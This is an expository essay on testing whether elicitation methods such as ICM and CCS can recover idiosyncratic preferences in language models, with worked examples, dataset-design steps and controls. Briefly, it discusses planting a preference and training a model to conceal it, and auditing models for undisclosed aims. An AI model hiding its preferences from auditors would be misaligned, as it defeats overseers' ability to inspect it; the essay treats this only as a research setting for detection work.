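# Testing whether preference elicitation can recover an idiosyncratic preference held by a language model

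## What it means for a model to hold an idiosyncratic preference

A large language model is a program that a laboratory trains on a large amount of text and then usually trains further to follow requests, a stage called instruction tuning. When asked which of two options it prefers, such a model will nearly always name one. Preference elicitation is the attempt to infer what the model tends to choose in general from answers like that or from its internal activity. Elicitation here means any procedure that tries to bring out what a model already knows or prefers without teaching it the answer.

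It is hard to know whether preference elicitation works. If a method reports that a model would rather explain a concept than recommend a product, it may have measured that model's preference, or it may have returned what a well-read person would guess about any model and happened to be right. One way to tell is to test the method on a preference that nobody could have guessed.

### A preference is a pattern of choices

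"Preference" here means a stable tendency to choose one kind of option over another across different wordings, option orders and repeated trials. It implies nothing about feelings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same way, for stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks, and takes no position on whether models have experiences. Its experiments rely on forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two tasks and then start on it.

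A single choice is weak evidence of a preference, because the model may be responding to the order of the options. Swapping the order tests for this. If a model picks Emma from "Emma or Olivia" and Olivia from "Olivia or Emma", it has favoured the first position rather than either name. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 200 pairs of first names, with each pair in both orders and under 50 wordings of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, picked the first-listed name 82% of the time. A model that chose purely by name would do so exactly half the time, since each pair appears in both orders. Haiku must therefore have picked the first-listed name both times in at least 64 of every 100 swapped pairs. When the options were numbers, order had less effect. Haiku chose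 the larger number 79% of the time and the first-listed one 63% of the time. This makes it a poor subject for studying name preferences but a decent one for studying number preferences.

Order effects also seem to grow as the preference gets weaker. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered models pairs of investments and counted how often a model chose the same position after the order was swapped. This happened in none of 1,260 comparisons where one investment was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that traded a higher return against a higher risk, and in 42% of pairs that were equally good according to the fitted model of each chooser's preferences. On this evidence, a choice that flips with the order need not mean that the measurement is broken, because often the model has little preference between the options.

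Rewording the question is the other check, and its results are messier. One of the 50 wordings that Blumer and colleagues used asked which item the model "would put first", which can also be read as a question about order. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly answered with the name that comes first alphabetically or the lower number. But "Please identify your preferred option among these two" was sometimes an outlier as well, and they could not tell why. Across all 50 wordings, the wording changed the strength of several preferences and occasionally their direction. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a similar spread in choices between short-term and long-term options. Across eight framings of the decision, some of the 30 models shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed.

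Any cut-off between "has a preference" and "has none" would therefore be somewhat arbitrary. It is better to report how often the choice stayed the same after a swap, and under which wordings.

### Idiosyncratic, as against shared

A preference is idiosyncratic when nobody could predict it from what most models, or most people, would choose. A preference for the number 7 is not idiosyncratic, because instruction-tuned models asked for a random number from 1 to 10 usually answer 7. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probability that open models give to each number, without relying on samples, and 7 was the most likely in 28 of 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format. In surveys that the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka pooled, 28.4% of 1,770 people asked to name a digit from 0 to 9 also said 7.

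A request for a random number isn't quite a request for a favourite. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) tested six models in seven languages and found that the answers also depend on the language of the prompt, so the preference for 7 may not be firm. Even if it is, it isn't idiosyncratic. This is a problem for anyone testing an elicitation method, because a method that ignored the model and always answered 7 would be right 28 times out of 33.

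The shortcut stops working when the range extends to 100. The number 42 leads more often than any other, but in at most 42% of the combinations, and 37 leads in only one. A method would need information from the model itself to get that combination right.

An odd answer can also be an accident, or a side effect of some general habit. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separate these possibilities with a formula from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. They had ten models rate over 100,000 words on scales such as arousal and morality, five times each, and split every rating into parts:

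rating = overall average + what all models share about this word + this model's habit of rating high or low + this model's own deviation on this word + noise

Only the fourth term is idiosyncrasy, and it made up 16.9% of the variance on average. That figure comes from ratings, not choices, so it does not apply to preferences, but the same way of dividing the variance does. A departure from the consensus counts as idiosyncratic only if it is tied to particular content and recurs when somebody asks again.

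### Why the unusual ones matter most

Wang and colleagues list three reasons to care about a model's preferences: the model may steer conversations towards tasks it prefers or work less hard on others, its preferences may clash with those of its users when it acts on their behalf, and its preferences may bear on claims about its welfare. Auditors also use elicited preferences to look for aims that a model pursues without disclosing them.

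Shared preferences are easy to detect. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 of the models they tested avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome, and a researcher could have learned this from any one of the 20. But if one model has an aim that no other model has, a method that relies on the consensus will give it the same reassuring report as the others, and will be wrong about the only model for which the audit mattered. The same problem arises for welfare, because if a model's preferences matter, treating it according to what most models prefer will be a mistake wherever its own preferences differ.

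### Whose preference is it?

Suppose an experimenter writes a few hundred pairs of lunch menus. Exactly one menu in each pair includes gouda, and the experimenter always marks that menu as correct. The target rule is the rule that defines the correct answers, in this case "Prefer the menu with gouda", and the golden labels are the correct answers. The experimenter then asks a model which menu is better, applies some elicitation method, and scores the result against the golden labels. The meaning of the score depends on where the preference for gouda came from, and there are three possibilities.

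The preference may be the experimenter's own. In that case the model has no information about which answers are right, and a sound method should do no better than guessing. If it does better, either the gouda menus differ from the others in some further way that the model already favours, or the labels have leaked. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) built a test of this sort in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, using a preference for poems about the sun.

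The fondness may instead be native, meaning that the model acquired it in ordinary training rather than for an experiment. A possible example comes from *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), in which Claude Fable 5 was asked to name a cheese and answered gouda in all eight runs, while models generally say cheddar. Those runs show that the answer is stable when the same question is repeated, but not whether it holds under other wordings. With a native preference, there is no known truth to check results against, so the experimenter has to derive the golden labels from the model's own choices. "Recovery" then means that one measurement predicts another, for example that answers to direct questions predict which menus the model later picks. Two measurements can agree because they share a flaw, such as a bias towards the first option, so agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a known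 truth.

The preference may instead be planted. The experimenter trains the model, perhaps on thousands of comparisons in which gouda wins, and so knows the right answer. The experimenter still has to confirm that the training worked by watching how the model chooses between menus it has never seen. If the training worked, the preference can be recovered in the fullest sense, because the model has it and there is an independent record of what it is. The method is somewhat artificial, though. A preference that comes from a short, deliberate burst of training may be easier to elicit than one that formed over the whole of ordinary training, so success on the first kind does not guarantee success on the second.

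A planted preference is concealed if the experimenter also trains the model not to report it. Asking the model directly should then fail, so a method has to recover the preference another way.

### Eliciting, teaching and describing

Whether a method counts as elicitation or training depends on who supplies the answers, not on whether the model's weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) change. Wen and colleagues adjust the weights by training a model on labels that the model itself produced, but their method still counts as elicitation because no outsider supplied the answers. An experimenter who pastes twenty pairs of menus into the prompt, with the gouda menu marked as correct in each, has taught the model the rule without changing any weights. The model will probably pick gouda in the twenty-first pair, but that would only show that the rule is easy to pick up from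 examples, not whether the model preferred gouda beforehand.

Predicting a model's new choices is enough to recover a preference, but describing the preference requires stating the rule in words. Either can be done without the other. In the name experiment of Blumer and colleagues, names that start with a vowel tended to win, and so did names popular among babies born in 2020. Features like these often go together, so a predictor that tracks one can score well on choices that the other drives. Wang and colleagues concede that the preferences they report could also be due to features that merely correlate with their labels.

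A model's own account doesn't resolve the question either. Coronado-Blázquez read the written reasoning of a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in text before it answers, and noticed that the number it seemed to settle on while reasoning often differed from the one it then gave. Researchers should therefore state in advance whether a test scores the prediction or the description.

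### Four reference points for a score

An accuracy of 65% is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the score expected from a method with no information about the target rule. With two options, the chance level is 50% as long as the correct answer appears in each position equally often. If the correct menu came first in 70% of the pairs, a method that always answered "first" would score 70%.

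The ceiling is the best score attainable on the dataset, and it can be well below 100%. One way to estimate it is to give a method the golden labels and measure its score. Wen and colleagues did this on a task of identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, and reached 80%, so a score of 65% on that task would be halfway between chance (50%) and the ceiling. For a native preference, the model's agreement with its own earlier choices gives an estimate of the ceiling, because inconsistent choices limit how well any method can predict later ones.

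A negative control is a test in which a sound method should find nothing. Ansari ran two ordinary random-number generators through the same analysis as the language models, and the results for both were almost perfectly even. Blumer and colleagues generated random rankings of their items and computed the same win rates from them. In one of these rankings, palindromes such as 131 won only 32% of their comparisons, although the ranking took no account of palindromes. Few pairs compared a palindrome with an ordinary number, and in a small set of comparisons chance can produce what looks like a preference.

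A positive control tests a method on a preference known to be present, which a sound method should find. The investments that were better on both return and risk are close to a positive control, since any reasonable chooser should take them and every model did. A planted preference is a more direct one. Without a positive control, if a method finds nothing, the preference may be absent or the method may be too weak to detect it.

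## A test built to be impossible: preferring poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed their poem test so that their own method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), would fail it. ICM has a language model label a dataset without human labels, and it had done well on several standard benchmarks. To show where it stops working, they imagined an experimenter who really likes poems about the sun.

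They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentions the word "sun", then filtered the pairs to make sure of this. The poem that mentions "sun" always carries the golden label. They then ran ICM on Llama 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, with only the instruction to judge which poem is better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

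The result appears in a chart, but neither the text nor the appendix states how many pairs of poems or runs there were, or what Llama scored with the golden labels in its prompt. The appendix gives dataset sizes only for three benchmarks. Llama's score with the golden labels, which is the ceiling for this test, is probably close to 100%, since the rule comes down to spotting a three-letter word and a model of this size is good at continuing a pattern. Anyone repeating the test should still report that score, because a result at chance is informative only if the model could have scored higher.

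### How ICM labels a dataset

ICM normally starts from a base model, one that has had its initial training on text but no instruction tuning. It takes unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful than Response B", and searches for a set of True and False labels that scores well on two measures.

The first is mutual predictability. Hide one label, show the model all the other claims with their labels, and read off the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. Do this for every label and add up the logarithms:

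P(D) = sum over all i of log P(label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims)

Here D is the labelled dataset. The logarithm of a probability is at most zero, so a P(D) close to zero means that the model can infer each label from the rest. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels reflect a single concept that makes sense to the model.

On its own, P(D) has a cheap solution, which is to label everything True. The second measure, logical consistency, is there to block it. I(D) counts contradictions between labels. In a comparison dataset, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true, and in a maths dataset, two solutions with different final answers cannot both be correct. When Wen and colleagues removed this term on a comparison dataset, ICM almost always collapsed into giving every claim the same label. The full score is

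U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability. They start with α = 50 and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

Trying every labelling is out of the question, since 1,000 claims have 2^1000 of them, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Pick a few claims, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Draw another claim. It may be one that already has a label, which gives the search a chance to correct early mistakes.
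3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the current labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the two claims involved and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if U(D) has gone up. If U(D) has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep it anyway with probability exp(Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

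The last step comes from simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts changes that lower the score, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first iteration and about a 5% chance after 128 iterations.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the repair in step 4 with addition. Suppose the labelled set contains "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7", both marked True, and the search then draws "5 + 5 = 10" and marks it True as well. The two claims about 5 + 5 can't both be true, so ICM can either mark the new one False or keep it as True and change "5 + 5 = 8" to False. The second option fits better with what the model has learned about arithmetic, so it should get the higher score, and the early error would be corrected.

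The repair seems to matter because the penalty for contradictions is small. With α at 50, a contradiction lowers the score by a point or two, about as much as a drop in one label's probability from 0.90 to 0.87. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score without the repair left many inconsistencies.

The number of random labels at the start also matters. With none, the model has too little context to infer the task and performs close to chance, but if every claim starts with a random label, the noise often traps the search in a bad region. Starting with eight random labels was a workable compromise.

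After the search, the experimenter uses the labels as prompt examples or training data and measures accuracy on claims that ICM did not label.

### What the method gets right

The failure on poems is informative because ICM did about as well as given labels on most of the other tasks Wen and colleagues tried. In the table, "no examples" means the base model answered without labelled examples, and "given labels" means it learned from labels supplied with the dataset.

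| Dataset | What the model judges | No examples | ICM | Given labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | whether an answer is true, on topics where misconceptions are common | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | which of two responses is more helpful and harmless | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Blog posts | which of two posts a man wrote | about 65% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

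The Alpaca row makes ICM look a little better than it is. Alpaca's training labels come from one annotator per item, while the correct answers in its test set come from a majority vote of four, so ICM beat a fairly noisy set of labels. The result on the blog posts is more impressive. Five people who tried the same task got 60% right, against about 80% for ICM, so ICM drew out an ability that the annotators mostly did not have.

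Finding the poem that mentions the sun is far easier than guessing whether a man wrote a blog post, and a text search would do it perfectly, so the difficulty of the rule does not explain the failure on the poems. The blog prompt asks which post a man is more likely to have written, and the model was trained on enough text by men and women to have an answer. The poem prompt asks which poem is better, but the golden labels mark which one mentions the sun.

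ICM has since worked on moral questions too, which also involve concepts that appear in ordinary text. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on ICM's labels reached 71.3–75.4% accuracy on moral judgements, close to a version trained on human labels.

Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and the model did substantially worse with it. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same with labels about people's opinions. ICM's errors are therefore probably not random. Wen and colleagues suspect that its labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task, including its mistakes. This is a drawback for maths, but it is useful for finding out what a model prefers, because the aim there is to recover the model's own view.

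### Which parts of ICM do the work

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM are necessary. They used the same datasets and measured how much each part could close the gap between the model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many golden examples in the prompt.

The simplest method was to put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This alone closed 53–93% of the gap. The examples show the model the kind of task and the form of the answer, though random labels can't teach it a rule. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example came within one percentage point of golden examples. On GSM8K, accuracy stopped improving at about 61%, compared with 68% for golden examples.

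Two more steps together closed 83–100% of the gap: bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next, and enforcing logical consistency after each round. Neither step maximises mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues had considered the most important part of their method. The experiment shows that ICM's results on these datasets can be obtained without its compute-intensive search. Mutual predictability may still matter, because bootstrapping may raise it indirectly by making each new label depend on earlier ones.

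The search takes a lot of compute because checking each new label requires running the model again on the whole labelled set, so the compute needed grows with the square of the number of labels. Labelling 256 examples with Llama 70B took hours on four high-end chips, while labelling 1,000 by bootstrapping took about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original results. With the official code, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the batch of 256 was complete. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. The original team confirmed that the settings were the same, and other researchers described similar problems. Stopping the search at its peak would not fix this, because finding the peak requires golden labels, which an unsupervised method is not supposed to have.

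The TruthfulQA score has a separate weakness, because its consistency rule uses the golden labels. The rule forces answers to the same question to share a label whenever their golden labels match. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are among the answers that share a golden label on a question about the biggest European city that does not host its national government. If the model labels London correctly with high confidence, the rule gives Rome and Moscow the correct label too. Some of the 90.9% may come from this leak rather than from the model's own predictions.

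The simpler unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing from using about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, and sometimes fell to near chance. Training on golden labels gained roughly 10 percentage points from the same increase. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger runs teach the model something new, which elicitation could not match.

The wording of the prompt may matter as much as the algorithm. In the forum discussion of the paper by Wen and colleagues, a reader replicating the work gave much of the credit to consistency and to the words that name the concept for each dataset, such as "truthfulness" or "helpfulness". This is one person's impression, but it fits the poem result, because "better" also names a concept and leads the model towards a poem's quality rather than its subject.

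### A worked example with four pairs

Shrivastava and colleagues did not run their simpler methods on the sun poems. A toy case with invented probabilities suggests what would happen if they did.

Consider four pairs of poems, where each pair has poems A and B and a label naming the preferred one. Suppose the model can predict a label from the other three with probability 0.9 when the labels follow the poems' quality, 0.8 when they follow the sun rule, and 0.5 when they come from coin flips. The probability is lower for the sun rule than for quality because the model is asked which poem is better, which inclines it to judge quality even though the sun pattern is easy to spot after three examples.

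| Labels follow | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Probability of each label | P(D) | Agreement with the sun rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quality | A | B | A | B | 0.9 | −0.42 | 2 of 4 |
| the sun rule | A | B | B | A | 0.8 | −0.89 | 4 of 4 |
| the reverse of the sun rule | B | A | A | B | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 of 4 |
| coin flips | B | B | A | A | 0.5 | −2.77 | 2 of 4 |

None of these labellings contains a contradiction, so I(D) is zero for all of them and only P(D) affects which one the search chooses. The search labels the pairs by quality, which agrees with the sun rule in half of them, the same as guessing. The algorithm has worked correctly and found the most coherent labels available, but they follow a rule that the experimenter didn't have in mind. A high coherence score therefore doesn't show that the labels match the target rule.

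This assumes that the better poem is equally likely to be the one with or without the sun, which the makers of a dataset have to check. It also assumes that quality is more salient to the model than the sun, which may not be true for every dataset. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that most methods settle on the most salient feature, even when the prompt specifies another.

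Even if the sun did stand out more than quality, with the sun labels scoring 0.9 and the quality labels 0.8, ICM would still have a problem, because the reverse rule, "prefer the poem without the sun", is just as coherent. Which rule it reached would depend largely on the random labels at the start. At least six of the eight starting labels will favour the sun poem in about one run in seven, and at least six will favour the other poem equally often. Some runs might then end near 100% and others near 0%, and the average would again be 50%. An average at chance can hide runs in which the method found the right feature but got the direction wrong, so it is worth reporting each run separately.

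The direction is much less of a problem when the prompt names a concept the model has learned. Wen and colleagues give the example of a labelling in which honesty is more harmless than lying, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. The reverse labelling is equally consistent, but the model assigns it a lower probability because it has learned what "harmless" means. This learned meaning also helps ICM recover from a bad start. When Wen and colleagues began a TruthfulQA run with labels that were all wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately, because later steps corrected the early errors. The phrase "which poem is better" doesn't specify a preference for the sun, so it would not correct a start that happened to favour poems without it.

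*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that maximising coherence amounts to preferring behaviour with a short description, and the pretrained model determines what counts as short. ICM optimises a close variant of this objective. On this account, a labelling does well if it adds little to what the model already expects. The sun rule and its reverse are both short to state, but using either one to answer "which poem is better" requires an extra instruction that nothing prompts the model to supply.

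### Why no method could have passed

The toy case is about ICM, but its conclusion applies to any elicitation method and any size of model. Suppose a second experimenter dislikes poems about the sun and uses the same poems, prompt and model. Every golden label would be reversed, but the method would have the same inputs and return the same answers. If it scored 70% for the first experimenter, it would score 30% for the second. Its average accuracy across the two is always exactly 50%.

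So a preference that leaves no trace in the model cannot be elicited from it. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the forum-length summary of their work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues write that there is "no way for our algorithm to discover that preference".

The dataset leaves one loophole. If exactly one poem in every pair mentions the sun, that pattern is a clue that somebody cared about the sun, and a method that compared all the pairs could detect it. The pattern wouldn't show whether the experimenter likes or dislikes such poems, but people who build datasets like this one are perhaps more likely to reward the feature than to punish it, so guessing that the experimenter likes them could beat chance. Nothing suggests that ICM did this. A more capable model that processes many pairs at once might, and its success would then show skill at inferring the purpose of an experiment.

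The poem test is a negative control for preference elicitation, and ICM scored at chance, as it should. The test also provides evidence against a general leak of the golden labels, though Wen and colleagues do not dwell on this. They were at first very sceptical of their benchmark scores, which looked too close to what training on the real labels would give. They repeated the experiment on different datasets, copied one dataset into a new file without its labels, and had a co-author replicate the findings with separate code. If a general fault in the code had leaked the labels into ICM, it should have done well on the poems too. The test can't rule out the leak in TruthfulQA, because that leak comes through a consistency rule that the poem dataset does not share.

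Wen and colleagues list the test as evidence that ICM cannot elicit concepts or skills unless they are "salient" to the pretrained model, but the test can't support a lesson that broad. Something can fail to be salient because the model has the concept or tendency but doesn't readily apply it to the task, or because the information isn't in the model at all. Llama surely has the concept of the sun, and if the prompt had asked which poem mentions it, ICM would very likely have found the right labels. But Llama has no information connecting the sun to this experimenter's idea of a better poem, so the test is an example of the second case. It leaves open whether ICM can bring out a preference that the model holds but seldom applies.

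Telling the model whose taste to predict can supply some of the missing information. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* ran ICM with a persona for each set of labels, for example a person from a particular country. On GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from many countries, the model reached 71.7% accuracy with ICM's labels and 71.2% with the real ones. The gains were large for Turkey and Jordan, not significant for Nigeria and Russia, and negative for Brazil. A description of a person helps only if the model has learned something relevant about similar people. For a taste peculiar to one experimenter, the description would have to more or less state the taste.

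### A model that does prefer sun poems

The natural companion experiment is to train a model to prefer poems that mention the sun, confirm that the preference holds for new poems, and then run ICM with the same prompt as before. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. There is some reason to expect that such a model would contain a detectable trace of the preference, since *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on a narrow topic leaves traces in a model's internal activity that researchers can use to identify the topic.

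Whether ICM would find the preference probably depends on how strong it is. In the toy case, suppose the training raises the predictability of the sun labels from 0.8 to 0.95 and leaves quality at 0.9. P(D) is then −0.21 for the sun rule and −0.42 for quality, so ICM should return the sun rule. It should also get the direction right, because "better" now means "has the sun in it" to this model, and the reverse rule has become less likely. But if the training raises predictability only to 0.85, the sun rule scores −0.65, which is still below quality. ICM would then score at chance on a model that does prefer sun poems, because it returns only one set of labels and quality is the stronger pattern.

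## Building a dataset that a method cannot pass by accident

The toy case with four pairs assumed that the better-written poem was as likely to mention the sun as not. Whoever builds the dataset has to make that true. If Claude writes livelier poems when a prompt tells it to include the sun, a method that chooses poems only by quality will score above 50% and seem to have recovered a preference for the sun. Quality would then be a competing feature, meaning a pattern in the data that a method may pick up instead of the target rule. Most of the work of building a test dataset is finding such features and making sure that following them doesn't raise a method's score.

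### The procedure

Suppose an experimenter wants 400 pairs of poems for the rule "prefer the poem that mentions the sun". The steps for building this dataset are the same whether the preference is the experimenter's own, native to the model, or planted in it.

1. Choose a target rule that a stranger could apply. "Contains the word 'sun'" is a good rule, although someone still has to decide about "sunset" and "Sunday". "Evokes sunlight" is a poor one. If two people label the same 50 poems separately and disagree on more than one or two, the golden labels are too noisy.
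2. Generate pairs that match in everything except the rule. Whatever two poems share, such as topic, form and length, cannot explain a choice between them. To check the match, blank out "sun" in one poem and a comparable noun in the other, and ask people to guess which poem had the sun. If they are right much more than half the time, the poems differ in other ways too.
3. Remove pairs in which both poems or neither satisfy the rule, as Wen and colleagues did. Such pairs have no correct answer, so they pull every score towards 50%, including the ceiling. Then compare the remaining poems again, because filtering can introduce a difference that wasn't there before.
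4. Balance the order. Put the sun poem first in 200 pairs and second in the other 200, or show every pair in both orders. If the rule "always pick the first poem" scores anything but 50%, this step has gone wrong.
5. Measure the competing features, such as quality, length, rhyme and mood, and make each one independent of the target rule or opposed to it. One-line rules like "pick the longer poem" are a quick check. A rule that scores well above 50% is a shortcut, and one that scores well below 50% can hide a real success.
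6. Check the ceiling. Put some pairs with golden labels into the prompt and see how well the model labels the rest. If the model gets only 70% right on a rule this simple, the labels may contain mistakes or the prompt may be confusing.
7. Set aside test pairs before tuning anything, and split them by topic, so that near-copies of a test poem don't turn up among the pairs used for tuning. If the score drops sharply on the test pairs, someone has probably fitted the method to quirks of the others.

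The second step is hard to do by matching alone, because nobody can list every way two poems might differ. With random assignment, the experimenter has a model write both poems without the sun, flips a coin, and adds the word to the poem the coin selects. Any difference between the original poems, including one nobody thought of, is then equally likely to favour either side. The insertion could still give the sun poem away, perhaps because the altered line reads badly, so the other poem should get a similar insertion, such as the moon.

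Some preferences are too complex to capture by changing one word. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) builds pairs of answers around what a particular user cares about, using points drawn up for each of that user's questions. The preferred answer addresses those points, while the rejected answer does not, though it may be fluent and factually sound. The two answers are meant to differ in how well they suit this user, not in general quality.

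Quality deserves the most care, because the prompt asks about it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark that shows how much work it takes to separate taste from more obvious signs of quality. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of its pairs, describes the process. Automatic filters removed about 15% of the data for objective defects. Eleven professional evaluators then trained for eight hours and scored each text from 0 to 3 on creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair stayed in only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on the winner and the scores differed by at least one point. An experimenter with sun poems can instead use the same kind of ratings to keep the pairs where the raters saw no clear winner.

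Removing errors and length differences between texts affects scores. In *Beyond Correctness*, which did this, the usual kind of reward model, which gives each text a single score for use in training, picked the preferred text only 52.7% of the time. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first reached 81.8%. The low figure may mean that ordinary reward models rely on grammar and length when those are available, although taste is also harder to predict than correctness.

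Labels based on people's taste also lower the maximum score a method can reach. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models on subjective everyday questions. They scored between 60.0% and 68.7%, while the same models scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on a benchmark of mostly correct-or-incorrect answers. The study connects this with earlier evidence that human labellers agree on such preferences only 70–80% of the time. A score of 68% would therefore be close to the best possible on that dataset but poor on the sun poems.

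Filtering should be checked because it can create an unintended competing feature. Canavan and colleagues report an example in Ctrl-Z, a dataset of computer commands in which the task is to tell malicious sequences from safe ones. They kept only runs that met conditions such as, for malicious runs, achieving the goal on exactly the tenth step. In the remaining runs, a weaker backup model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A rule based only on the presence of the backup model's commands would rate a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one 79% of the time, counting ties as half. When the training data was almost all safe, only one of the methods they tested scored above 75% on that measure. Nothing indicates that any method used the shortcut, but if one had scored 79%, it would have been hard to tell whether the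 shortcut was the reason.

### What a method scores if it finds only quality

Suppose the experimenter now has 400 pairs, and raters have marked the better-written poem in each. If the sun poem is better in 200 pairs, a method that chooses by quality alone scores 50%. If the sun poem is better in 240 pairs, the same method scores 60%, although it has recovered nothing about the sun. If the sun poem is always worse, the method scores 0%.

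The score that means "found nothing but quality" is therefore whatever share of the pairs has the better poem on the sun side. Call that share q. If a method follows the sun rule in a fraction r of the pairs and quality in the rest, then

score = r + (1 − r) · q

If r is 30%, the score is 65% when q is 50%, 72% when q is 60%, and 30% when q is zero. So if the method does fall back on quality, a score of 30% on the dataset where q is zero is better evidence of recovery than a score of 60% on the dataset where q is 60%.

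That proviso matters because a method may also be guessing. On a dataset where the sun poem is always worse, random guessing scores 50%, so applying the formula would wrongly suggest that the method follows the sun rule half the time. Making quality independent of the rule avoids this problem if the experimenter scores the two halves of the data separately.

| What the method does | Sun poem better written (200 pairs) | Sun poem worse written (200 pairs) | All 400 |
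|---|---|---|---|
| follows quality | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| follows the sun rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| follows the sun rule in 30% of pairs, quality in the rest | 100% | 30% | 65% |
| prefers poems without the sun | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows have the same overall score for different reasons. Without the split, nobody could tell whether the method had found the wrong feature or nothing at all.

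An opposed dataset, where the competing feature always favors the wrong answer, is still useful as a quick, strict check. If a method scores 90% on it, the method can't simply be picking the better-written poem. But a method that had learned to pick the worse-written poem would score 100%, so a high score still needs checking. Independent features are the safer default. They also allow for several features at once. For example, quality, length and rhyme make eight combinations, with 50 of the 400 pairs in each.

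Independence ensures that a method gains no advantage by following a competing feature, but the feature is still there to follow. In Ctrl-Z, the safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so length can't help tell them apart. Yet in a forum post about their work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues partly attribute the low scores on this dataset to salient features such as answer length.

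### Where the design comes from

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of deliberately adding a competing feature, then scoring a method against both that feature and the truth. The paper tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had proposed as a way to find out, without labels, what a model takes to be true.

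CCS gives the model each question twice, once with "Yes" appended and once with "No", and records the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it reads the text. A small classifier, called a probe, turns each set of activations into a probability that the answer is true. CCS trains the probe to make this quantity small:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalises the probe if the two probabilities don't add up to one. The second penalises it if neither probability is close to zero, which stops it from assigning 50% to everything. The hope was that few things in a model other than its knowledge would be this consistent.

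Farquhar and colleagues proved that the formula gives no basis for this hope. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", p(yes) can be set to 1 and p(no) to 0 when the question has the property, and the other way round when it doesn't. Both terms are then exactly zero, so the property is as good a solution as the truth. Training may still favour some solutions over others, so they ran experiments to see whether a trained probe would learn such a property.

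Researchers took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompt. CCS and two simpler methods predicted sentiment well with the ordinary prompts, but accuracy fell to 50% with the extra word. Measuring only sentiment would have suggested that the methods found nothing. However, the two simpler methods separated "Banana" from "Shed" very accurately, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The CCS results split into two groups, even though the 50 runs differed only in the random numbers from which each probe started.

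Farquhar and colleagues admit that real data would not contain a stray word at the end of a review. Their next version instead added a character's opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative", again at random, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, they had to repeat the opinion emphatically to get an equally clear result. Finally, they removed the explicit opinion and used a prompt that showed Alice getting topic questions right except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, while the simpler methods mostly gave the right one.

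It is unclear what the probes had found in the middle experiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same score by checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the proposed answer, without representing anybody's opinion. Sun poems raise the same doubt, since a method might respond to warm weather or daytime instead of the sun.

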